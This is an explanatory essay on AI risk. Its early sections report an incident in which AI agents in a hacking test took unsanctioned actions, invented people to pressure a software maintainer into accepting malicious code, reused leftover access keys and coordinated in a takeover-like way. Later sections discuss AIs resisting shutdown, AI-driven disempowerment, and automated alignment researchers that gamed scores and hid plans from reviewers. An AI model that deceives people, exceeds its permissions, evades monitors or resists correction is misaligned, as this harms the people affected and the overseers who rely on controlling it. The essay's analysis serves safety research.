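Four days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, agents began to misbehave in tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had set seven models a hacking challenge and run it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used.

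In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

No agent had to escape this time, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

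The misconduct went on between 25 and 28 July. General security monitoring picked it up when data left by an unusual route, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no system for watching these tests as they ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. The safeguards had been good enough for weaker AIs and had not broken, but nobody had checked whether they were still good enough for the newer models.

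### Three readings of July

Narayanan and Kapoor see the incidents as evidence of continuity, because the misbehaviour came to light while it was still fairly harmless. On AI as Normal Technology, they attribute their underestimate of AI hacking to the unevenness of AI's abilities. They think hacking is unusual because agents can do so much of it without human help. They therefore see what happened in July as an urgent warning about hacking, but don't accept that rogue agents are bound to be catastrophic in general. They note that the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. They consider it an open question whether companies will now behave differently, and see this as a test of how useful their framework is.

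People did find out before anything terrible happened. The argument that the agents were bad at covering their tracks is less convincing. METR found that when agents discussed falsifying their records, they always wanted to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI saw little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Since the agents apparently weren't trying to hide from people, the fact that people caught them tells us little about how well they could hide if they tried.

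Christiano's conclusion is much more pessimistic. According to Christiano and Wiblin, the break-in unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents found one another, organised themselves, gained access to more and more systems and eventually took over the machines running their test. But they didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano blames training that rewards high scores and, like Karnofsky, fears that punishing cheating may teach a model to hide it.

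Other details from July support Christiano's view. On 19 July, agents running a different research model regained administrator control at OpenAI using access keys that earlier agents had left behind, so cutting off the earlier agents had not removed all the access they had gained. The agent in the AISI tests also treated a person as an obstacle, at least in a small way, when it invented people to wear down a volunteer. One of Christiano's two missing steps may therefore have appeared within two weeks, though it was in another company's model and the agent may have thought the volunteer was fictional.

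There is also evidence against his view. When Hugging Face cut the agents off, some of them assumed that the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover, which is not how one would expect a power-seeking AI to react. But this evidence is weak, because the most important coordinators had all stopped running a day earlier, for reasons METR couldn't establish.

According to thezvi, Christiano thinks that people might struggle to recover from a similar incident involving a much more capable model. thezvi suspects that many readers stop agreeing here, and he lists several better endings. For example, an AI that had secured its reward might lose interest in further control, or people might notice in time.

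Leike and Garriga-Alonso offer a third reading, based on repeated attempts. Garriga-Alonso now thinks developers can fail many times, survive and learn from their mistakes, which makes alignment much easier than if they had to get it right first time, as many people once expected. Leike says developers can improve safeguards step by step along with the models. Researchers also deliberately create misaligned models in small, safe experiments so they can practise on them.

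If AI improves faster and repairs don't speed up, developers have fewer chances to remove dangerous faults. Suppose they get six rounds of testing and repair before AI can cause a catastrophe, and each round has an even chance of removing a particular fault. The fault then has a 1.6% chance of surviving. If AI improves twice as fast, there is time for only three rounds, and the chance rises to 12.5%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that testing can never reveal the fault, perhaps because the AI behaves well during tests. The fault's chance of surviving is then 11% with six rounds and 21% with three, and extra rounds can't bring it below 10%.

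The events of July give this argument mixed support. Nobody died, and OpenAI learned a good deal. But it had at least three chances to learn before the break-in, and the improvements it made afterwards did not prevent another escape in September. Developers can learn from failure, but here they learned more slowly than the agents found new ways out.

### What would separate the readings?

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether such behaviour emerged suddenly, whether they can trace it to particular training runs, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR's own investigation of the break-in didn't cover these questions. OpenAI's technical report gives a partial answer, which suggests that the behaviour developed gradually. OpenAI reviewed its training records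 and found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden systems increased over the course of training. Unauthorised communication stayed about as common as before, but serious cases rose sharply.

These trends existed before July, but OpenAI found them only when it looked afterwards. A better test would be for developers to publish a forecast of how often their next model will overstep its limits, then compare that forecast with the model's behavior. Several accurate forecasts in a row would be good evidence for continuity. A forecast that was badly wrong about a model that had passed its earlier tests is roughly what Soares would expect.

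Researchers could also test how far the July agents would have gone by putting copies of the same models in a sealed simulation and giving them chances to deceive or disable their human overseers. If the copies consistently refused, Christiano's comparison with a takeover would look much weaker. But recognising the simulation could itself lead an agent to refuse or to go ahead.

Whether developers learn from failure depends on whether their repairs remove faults or hide them. They could test this by training a model not to cheat, then measuring both its actions and its written reasoning in unfamiliar settings. A drop in cheating everywhere would support Leike's view, while a drop only where the model is monitored would support Christiano's. Christiano expects better scoring and fixes for known cheats to help with the next few generations of models, according to Patel, but he thinks no current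 method has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence.

The speed of detection is easier to measure. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running their first commands on one machine to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor picking up worrying behaviour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Had this process been in place and worked, staff would have stopped July's agents with about 12 hours to spare. Agents working 13 times as fast would leave no margin. Future incident reports could show whether the margin is growing or shrinking, if there are more incidents and people survive them. One of the investigators of July's break-in wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

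## Would humans keep their place in an economy of partly aligned AIs?

People could lose their place in the economy even after early years in which safeguards hold, nobody loses control of a dangerous system, and partly aligned AIs do most of the world's work while treating people decently. AIs that seek resources could gradually crowd out everyone else. Or companies and governments that no longer need people could stop serving them, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

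### Arnold's argument from evolution

Arnold makes the argument about crowding out in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, after granting the optimists most of what they hope for. He takes much of it from Robin Hanson, an economist who has long studied how an economy of digital minds might work. It has five steps:

1. Digital minds are easy to copy and alter.
2. At least one lineage, meaning an AI with its copies and successors, tries to gain as many resources as it can.
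3. No authority or coalition is strong enough to stop it.
4. The unclaimed resources of the solar system run out, and rivals have already taken or are contesting whatever lies beyond.
5. Lineages that take more then leave more descendants, which inherit the same tendency.

This creates selection pressure, because the lineages that gain resources fastest become a growing share of the population, whether or not anybody wants this. For most of history, the human population grew until most people lived close to subsistence. In the past few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, leaving a surplus that people can spend on things like protecting weaker groups. Minds that can copy themselves in seconds could bring back near-subsistence conditions very quickly.

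Arnold thinks that even well-meaning AIs would face the pressure. He describes playing Factorio, a video game about building factories on a planet with native creatures. He tried not to harm them, but the only oil he could find lay under one of their colonies. He eventually found oil elsewhere, but this took a lot of time. When other natives attacked his mines, he noticed how easily he could tell himself that destroying their camp would be merciful. A game is weak evidence about AIs, but Arnold also gives historical examples. European states divided up Africa, and the United States kept pushing native peoples onto worse land. The people who did this had ordinary human values, which didn't reliably protect the weak from the strong.

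An AI might remove the temptation by changing its own motives. A commenter doubts that many would, since billionaires could already bind themselves by giving their money away and few do. Arnold answers that AIs would be much better at changing themselves. But all their successors would have to keep the changed motives too, and any that didn't could grow faster.

The third step seems weakest to me. Arnold's scenario begins with defences that can stop runaway AIs all over the planet, so he needs to explain why they couldn't also stop an expansionist lineage. He argues that no defence is likely to withstand a rival that has taken the resources of many stars. Another commenter points out that if people could make one region of space impossible to conquer, they would lose the rest of the universe but wouldn't die out. The commenter doesn't see how anyone could do this, though a defence might also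 work by making the region not worth attacking.

### How quickly could selection work?

Arnold's forecast that most biological humans would die out within 10 to 80 years also covers outcomes that aren't clearly death, such as people becoming digital minds without clearly having consented. He is unsure of the forecast because he doubts that his model captures everything important. In a footnote, he calls 80 years "very unrealistic" and says he was imagining the most optimistic version that seemed at all coherent.

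As an example of what this forecast requires, suppose an expansionist lineage starts with 1% of all resources and grows at 12% a year, while everyone else grows at 10%. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and rises by about 1.8% a year (1.12/1.10). The lineage therefore holds half of all resources after ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10), or about 255 years. If the growth rates are 120% and 100%, it takes about 48 years.

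| | 12% against 10% | 120% against 100% |
|---|---|---|
| The lineage matches all the others together | 255 years | 48 years |
| It holds 90% of all resources | 377 years | 71 years |
| It holds 99% | 510 years | 96 years |
| It matches the others after starting with one millionth | 767 years | 145 years |

One expansionist lineage could be enough, because cutting its starting share from 1% to 0.0001% only triples the time it needs to match the others combined. Starting at 1%, it would have to outgrow them by about 6% a year to match them within 80 years, or by 58% a year to match them within 10. Arnold's forecast therefore requires either a very large growth advantage or an economy that grows much faster than today's.

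A smaller share may do people no harm while everyone's resources are growing, but that changes when growth stops. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Sun produces about 19 trillion times as much. Energy use would reach the Sun's whole output in about 44 years if it doubled every year, or about 320 years if it grew 10% a year. After that, a lineage in the solar system could grow only by taking energy from others or using its own more efficiently. If the faster lineage kept its relative advantage once the total was fixed, everyone else's share would fall from a half to a tenth in another 23 years.

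The example assumes that the advantage lasts and passes unchanged to every copy. But an expansionist lineage might split into factions that fight each other, or lose so much in conflicts that peaceful traders outgrow it. The table also measures shares of resources rather than deaths, and a lineage with half the solar system might leave the Earth alone when a much smaller one would not.

### Institutions that no longer need people

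People could also lose their place even if no AI is expansionist. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. In America, pay for labour is about 60% of output and consumer spending is about 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who are willing to obey. This dependence gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

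If AIs do all this work instead, workers stop earning wages and have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If AIs also staff its police and army, there are no human officers or soldiers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives off income such as oil revenue and therefore needs less from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say this can make a state less responsive to the public. The comparison supports their argument but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs its citizens to work. Many governments also spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work, partly because they vote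 and younger people expect to grow old. But retired people live among workers who care about them. No country has yet been able to do without most people's work, so these examples don't show whether governments would still look after people if that happened.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and materials. Suppose people's incomes rise by 3% a year, but AI demand raises the price of necessities by 8% a year. The quantity of necessities people can buy halves in about 15 years. After 50 years, their incomes have more than quadrupled, but they can buy less than a tenth as much.

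All this could happen even if every AI were obedient. A pension fund might ask its AI for the best return, and the AI might sell farmland to a company that wants to build data centres. That sale would make food slightly more expensive, and many similar decisions would make it much more expensive, though nobody chose that result. A fund that refused to sell would earn less than its rivals, much as an AI company that slows down for safety may lose customers.

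Experiments give some support to the idea that AIs can behave badly as a group even if each behaves well on its own. Großmann cites work by Shen and colleagues, who compared single AIs with organisations of several AIs, using models that Anthropic had trained to follow its written principles. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concludes that developers can't assume alignment will carry over from individual AIs to groups or from groups to society. He acknowledges that no such study has shown that the individual AIs were perfectly aligned.

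Voters could use the state to repair the damage, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income. This would deal with the poverty, but it would also make citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore worry that repairing one institution may strain another. They suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries gain by evading them.

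*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair challenge, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote and might use their votes to interrupt it. They would have to do so while their votes still mattered and their government could risk falling behind others. Relative disempowerment makes that harder, since people may be getting richer just when they would need to object. To stay safe, they would need institutions that kept serving them out of law or habit long after the economic reason to do so had gone.

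### Would law and property protect people?

Hanson accepts much of the reasoning about competition but is far less worried about the result. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that fear of punishment and disapproval, more than altruism, usually keeps people from robbing or overthrowing one another. AIs without human morals could obey the law for the same reasons. A group of AIs strong enough to seize human property would also have to worry about setting a precedent that a stronger group might later use against them.

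The AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses a similar argument, that property rights are a stable way for different parties to coordinate. If AIs used property rights to keep the peace among themselves, taking people's property could make every other property claim less secure.

The argument holds only if AIs can't easily exclude people from the law's protection. Arnold's historical examples suggest that powerful groups can often exclude others in this way. European states took land across Africa while largely respecting property at home. Everybody could see whom the property rules protected, so the thefts didn't undermine those rules at home. AIs might find it just as easy to distinguish themselves from people. For the law to protect people indefinitely, either its enforcers would have to remain able to punish the strongest AIs, or those AIs would have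 to keep seeing an attack on people as a threat to themselves.

Even perfectly secure property wouldn't necessarily keep people in charge. Hanson divides the world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things they need, and everybody else. He expects the last group, which includes almost everyone today, to fall behind as AI becomes more valuable. If AI took most jobs suddenly, most people could starve without charity or other help. He proposes insurance that would pay out in that case from a worldwide portfolio of assets such as hardware, energy and land. People would have to buy it, or have somebody buy it for them, before they lost their wages.

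People who own capital could still end up with less than half of it. Suppose they start with 90% of all capital and AIs hold the rest. Both earn a 10% return each year, but people spend 3% of their wealth and AIs spend 1%. People's wealth then grows at 7% a year and AIs' at 9%, so people's share falls below half after about 119 years. By then people are also about 3,000 times richer, if the economy can grow that much. If the AIs that manage people's wealth also keep 1% of it for themselves each year, people lose their majority in under 80 years. Hanson acknowledges that managers who are hard to supervise tend to take such a cut, but says economists have found no evidence that the cut grows as the manager becomes cleverer than the owner.

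Kulveit and colleagues cite two further reasons for doubt. The researcher Beren Millidge points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution, despite starting with most of the wealth. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggest that people might become too weak to defend their property. Many of the landowners stayed comfortable after losing power, which is encouraging in one way, but they didn't share the country with beings that could use their food supply more productively. Capital would protect people only while it paid enough to buy necessities and courts upheld their claims.

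Hanson doesn't promise that people would stay at the centre of civilisation, and he thinks AIs might earn their better positions fairly, under the rules that now decide which people run things. According to Arnold, Hanson answers critics of such futures by asking whether they oppose all change. Arnold agrees that anything powerful enough to prevent every bad change might also stop many good ones. But we can accept that our descendants will be very different and still object to a change that kills the people alive now. Our AI successors also might not feel anything. Arnold expects evolution to preserve strategic thinking, since AIs would need it to compete, but he sees no strong reason why it would preserve consciousness.

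### Would AIs with legal rights keep the peace?

Hanson thinks people should avoid enslaving AIs that might resent it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving highly capable AIs some rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that this would protect people even from AIs with aims very different from ours.

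Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its aims overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather replace it with one whose aims overlap by 80%. The partly aligned AI therefore expects the company to switch it off or retrain it, and has reason to resist. *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that such AIs would have reason to escape or to ask for legal freedoms.

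Salib and Goldstein describe the conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two AI firms. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. A promise not to attack doesn't help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it.

Contracts let people and AIs make small trades that courts can enforce. People might, for example, give an AI computing power in return for a new medicine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side more than the 5,000 it could gain from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein point to evidence that trade reduces violence between groups of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and about twice as many studies link trade to peace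 as find the opposite.

They say that valuing future trades less than present ones would generally just increase the number of trades needed. This is true only if the discount is small. If each trade counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300 (3/0.01). For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06% a trade. A patient AI that trades every day would easily meet this limit, which allows it a discount of about 20% a year, but one that trades once a year would have to be extraordinarily patient. A chance that trade will end has the same effect as impatience, so an AI that expects to outgrow its need for people has less reason to keep the peace.

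Trust also matters, because mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when trade is very valuable. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, and it gets nothing if it cooperates while people attack. Cooperating is then better for the AI only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to cooperate too. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of about 17% is enough. Laws that people could repeal after the next election might not make AIs confident enough that people will cooperate.

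The biggest difficulty is that people must keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in existing resources would end once those resources had gone to whoever valued them most, and that people would then have to live by their work. They argue that people could find work even if AIs were better at everything. For example, if repairing a server would take computing time worth $500 to an AI, the AI would do better to pay a person $200 to repair it.

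This stops working if people use the same scarce resource as the AIs. People don't need computer chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips might hire them. But an AI that is short of energy would gain more by taking the energy people use for food and heating. Salib and Goldstein say that AIs would then have a strong incentive to let people starve. Even when hiring people is worthwhile, the wage may not cover the cost of living. The proposal therefore works only if chips, or something else that people hardly use, remain the scarcest resource for as long as people depend on trade. In the example where energy use doubles every year, energy would probably become scarce within a few decades.

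Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because any of these could upset the balance. These limits would remove the first step of Arnold's argument, since a lineage that can't copy or alter itself can't evolve very far. But someone would have to enforce them against every AI in the world, including those owned by people in other countries, and Arnold assumes that no such authority exists. Legal rights might keep the peace for some time and make AIs more willing to accept enforcement, but they couldn't replace it.

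### Could AIs stop the selection themselves?

Intelligent AIs would probably notice that competition is wasteful when it destroys almost everything the competitors value. They might agree to limit expansion, and could perhaps inspect one another's code to verify compliance. A fairly small levy on the expansionist lineage might be enough. In the example with 12% and 10% growth, taking about 1.8% of its wealth each year would cancel its advantage. In the faster example, the levy would have to be about 9%. The coalition would have to start collecting while the lineage was still weak enough to be forced to pay, and continue indefinitely.

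Arnold accepts that an agreement of this kind would solve the problem he describes. He quotes a comment by Eli Tyre, who would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never became good enough at coordinating to make one. But Tyre worries that before then, AIs that are better at seizing resources and producing similar successors will spread, so the values an agreement eventually protects may not be the ones the first AIs had.

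Concern for people is especially likely to disappear. Suppose half of all AIs spend 1% of their resources on people in each round of growth, and the other half are identical except that they spend nothing on people. After about 460 rounds, the caring AIs hold only 1% of all resources. If a round takes a year, that leaves centuries to reach an agreement, but if AIs go through 100 rounds a year, it leaves less than five years. Arnold similarly warns that a delay of one calendar year could give AIs hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time to change.

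Tyre notes an exception that could give people more time. A very patient AI could focus entirely on growth and act on its other values only once it had secured an agreement. Selection wouldn't remove its concern for people, because that concern wouldn't slow its growth in the meantime. But people would have to survive until then, and protecting them takes resources.

AIs also wouldn't need to include people in their agreement. Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences would cooperate against humanity. This is a serious objection, because the skills that let AIs stop competing with one another would also help them divide up what people own. Coordination among AIs would save people only if enough of the AIs in the agreement still cared about humans, or if people still had enough power to insist on being included.

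## Can the gradual period be used to finish the work on alignment?

If people solved alignment while they still held most of the power, they wouldn't have to hope that stronger AIs happened to care about them. The most popular plan is still to keep early AIs safe enough to use and have them help align later ones. People would trust each stronger system only as far as the evidence allows.

### What has to outpace what

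Carlsmith describes the task with two quantities. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or used so far. Its safety range covers every AI it could build and use safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range, and three factors determine whether it succeeds:

- **Safety progress** extends the range, for example through better training, tighter limits on what AIs can do, and stronger defences in the rest of the world.
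- **Risk evaluation** tells developers where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where the next model is likely to land.
- **Capability restraint** keeps developers from going past the edge, whether through their own caution, an agreement or a law.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

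Suppose we could measure an AI's power on a single scale. The frontier is at 50 and rises by 5 points a month, while the edge of the safety range is at 70 and rises by 3. The frontier will reach the edge in 10 months. If evaluators might be placing the edge 10 points too high, a careful developer has to slow down after five months. Tests that halved the possible error would allow another two and a half months. After that, the developer can safely advance only as fast as the edge does, at 3 points a month.

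AIs could help with all three factors by writing tests, forecasting risks and monitoring an agreement to slow down. But they would also speed up capability research. If they tripled the speed of the frontier but only doubled the speed of safety progress, the frontier would reach the edge in about two months instead of ten.

Sceptics expect AI labour to go mainly to capability research, because it earns companies more and is easier to score. METR's finding that models do much better on tasks with checkable answers supports this view, because the hardest alignment questions have no such answers. More AI labour therefore makes restraint more important, unless developers deliberately give a large share of that labour to safety.

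Each developer also has its own frontier and range, so one careless company can cause a disaster even if the others wait. Published safety research helps because it extends every developer's range.

### Does the plan assume what it needs to prove?

One objection is that the plan is circular, because people must already trust an AI to rely on its alignment research. An AI with hidden aims could propose a training method with a subtle flaw that preserves those aims in its successor, or hold back its best ideas, as Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed.

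Honest AIs could also fail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that a chain of AIs, each helping to align the next, could fail. An AI might sabotage the research. The AIs and their human colleagues might find no solution, in which case people would at least know that they had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AIs noticed. The paper concentrates on this last possibility, arguing that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so the errors could be systematic and leave people falsely confident.

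Defenders of the plan reply that the first AIs that do alignment research only need to be good enough to help align a slightly stronger system, not trustworthy enough to run the world. People can still understand much of what an AI of roughly human ability does, test it repeatedly and survive its mistakes. Such an AI also might not scheme against its makers. If it didn't, developers could improve it through ordinary trial and error, though they would still rely on it behaving as well on work they couldn't check directly.

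The amount of labour available for alignment might be enormous. Suppose a company could run 60,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and 50 times as fast, and gave a fifth of them to alignment. In two months, those 12,000 researchers would do about eight years' work each, or 100,000 researcher-years in total. Work that needs large experiments would go much more slowly than purely theoretical work, because it would have to wait for chips.

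That much research would be very hard to check. A thousand human experts working for the same two months would put in about 167 person-years, so each would have to review research 600 times as fast as a human researcher could produce it. People would have to check samples or leave most of the checking to other AIs. Checking is easier if the AIs write proofs or run experiments that others can repeat, and much harder if they write philosophical arguments about what a superintelligence would want.

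Risk also accumulates over a chain of AIs. If each handover to a stronger system has a 95% chance of going well, ten in a row have about a 60% chance. The reply works better if each success makes the next handover safer. If the first handover carries a 10% risk and the risk halves each time after that, the chance that every handover goes well stays above 81%, however long the chain is. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to fear the opposite, since an unnoticed error in one generation could make the next handover riskier.

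Some critics would agree with the other side that if people had AIs at the level of top experts that honestly tried to do good research, even on questions whose answers nobody could check, the rest would probably go well. But they doubt that current methods can produce such AIs. A method that works on today's models may not work on an AI that can do years of open-ended research, and such an AI may already be dangerous. The circularity is therefore worst at the start of the chain, where people have to establish trust without much help from AIs they already trust.

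### What automated researchers have done so far

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of the plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small, openly available models, one kind at a time.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
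| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows is false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets somebody's demographic group shape what it writes |
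| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five copies of Claude worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It could then see its score and build on the other copies' findings. Another copy checked the code beforehand and rejected any method that used test data or simply imitated a stronger model.

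Chen and colleagues measured success with three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, they calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. They combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, while an ordinary average would give it a third. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, because a model can easily be harmless if it is no longer useful.

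The AIs improved the scores on all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AIs had never seen. The best methods usually reduced misbehaviour in longer conversations where an automated auditor tried to provoke it, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the repairs were incomplete, and in separate experiments on sycophancy, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

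To compare the AIs with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had written about at least one of the failures. These researchers proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten failures. The AIs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An hour of an AI's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a person's.

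The contest was far from equal. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The AIs' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so part of their advantage was probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The AIs did about equally well whether they started from a human idea or chose their own, which suggests that people are no longer needed to propose methods for problems of this kind. But people chose the ten failures and the tests, and much of the judgement goes into those choices.

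Chen and colleagues caught the AIs doing the research cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, or it disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of this affected the reported methods, and the AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, so it can't show how often a more careful cheat would succeed.

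A smaller experiment came closer to the full plan, because the model doing the research was slightly weaker than the one it was aligning. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet also used the same kind of audit that produced the 65% to guide its improvements, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

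### The failures nobody has tested for

A model that passes these tests may still have other faults. If a model had 20 serious faults and researchers had tests for ten, fixing those ten perfectly would leave the other ten. For example, a test for reward hacking might have caught some of what the agents did in July's break-in at Hugging Face, but none of the ten failures these tests cover includes hundreds of agents organising themselves through a hidden message board.

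Rare faults are also hard to find. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, an audit of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it. In a product with ten million conversations a day, the same fault would appear about 100 times a day.

Chen and colleagues accept that AIs have nothing to work towards when nobody has written a test. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's new failures from those of earlier generations. This might work well if failures develop gradually, but it would be least reliable at the kind of sharp break Soares predicts.

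Their method also depends on quick results. An AI that needs half an hour for each trial can run 48 trials a day on one chip. If a fault appeared only after an agent had worked for a week, the same chip could run about 52 trials a year. Chen and colleagues fear that this delay could make alignment improve more slowly than capability. They haven't tested whether their repairs survive later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

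Automated research already seems useful for faults that people can describe and measure. The harder part of alignment is finding out what else could go wrong in a stronger system, and that probably needs more time than companies' voluntary pauses of a few weeks provide.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to gain that time. *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which governments follow a policy called Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend the policy, calling it "the least bad plan we currently know of" in their announcement, but they don't expect governments to adopt it.

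The dates below come from the scenario and from ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese report on it.

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race; they pause new models but keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most of the world's countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–2035 | Developers proceed in stages, up to the level of top human experts |
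| 2035–2039 | Capabilities stay at that level while researchers finish the work on alignment and learn to verify it |
| From 2040 | Developers move on to superintelligence, with AIs checking each new generation |

Society would keep changing during the pause. ITmedia reports that in the scenario, AIs and robots do about 85% of the work by 2035 and the economy grows by about 100% a year. The American government pays each citizen a dividend of around a million dollars a year. People would depend on the state for their income well before anyone had solved alignment, which is the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

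The two governments wouldn't have to trust each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the huge electricity use of large data centres, then move them to licensed sites that the other side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

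Plan A would also make AI research public. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo wants companies to reveal "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model). Outsiders could then check the companies' safety work, including any alignment research done by AIs. Many more people could look for the errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear, though the circularity would remain. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in their systems.

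In Carlsmith's terms, the deal provides capability restraint, which gives researchers extra time to work on the other two factors. They may still not succeed in that time.

It also doesn't propose waiting forever, for three reasons that Astral Codex Ten gives. Arms control agreements often collapse, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A country could use hidden chips to build a dangerous AI, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade with 1.5% of the chips. And as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous AI might eventually need so little hardware that no inspector could find it.

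Politics may be the largest obstacle. Axios mentions a gridlocked Congress and tension with China, though Kokotajlo told it that recommending what would actually be good is still worthwhile. Semafor reports that AI accelerationists have also criticised the plan, and quotes Kokotajlo as saying, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the follow-up post *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) says that the team is still very uncertain about the best strategy and asks other researchers to study whether the plan is feasible.

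### How long could an agreement last?

Gan, whose takeoff model appeared earlier, also asks how long such an agreement could last. In Gan's scenario, two countries stop improving their AIs, and the one that is behind is tempted to secretly restart. The leader has to discover this and resume its own work before the other overtakes it.

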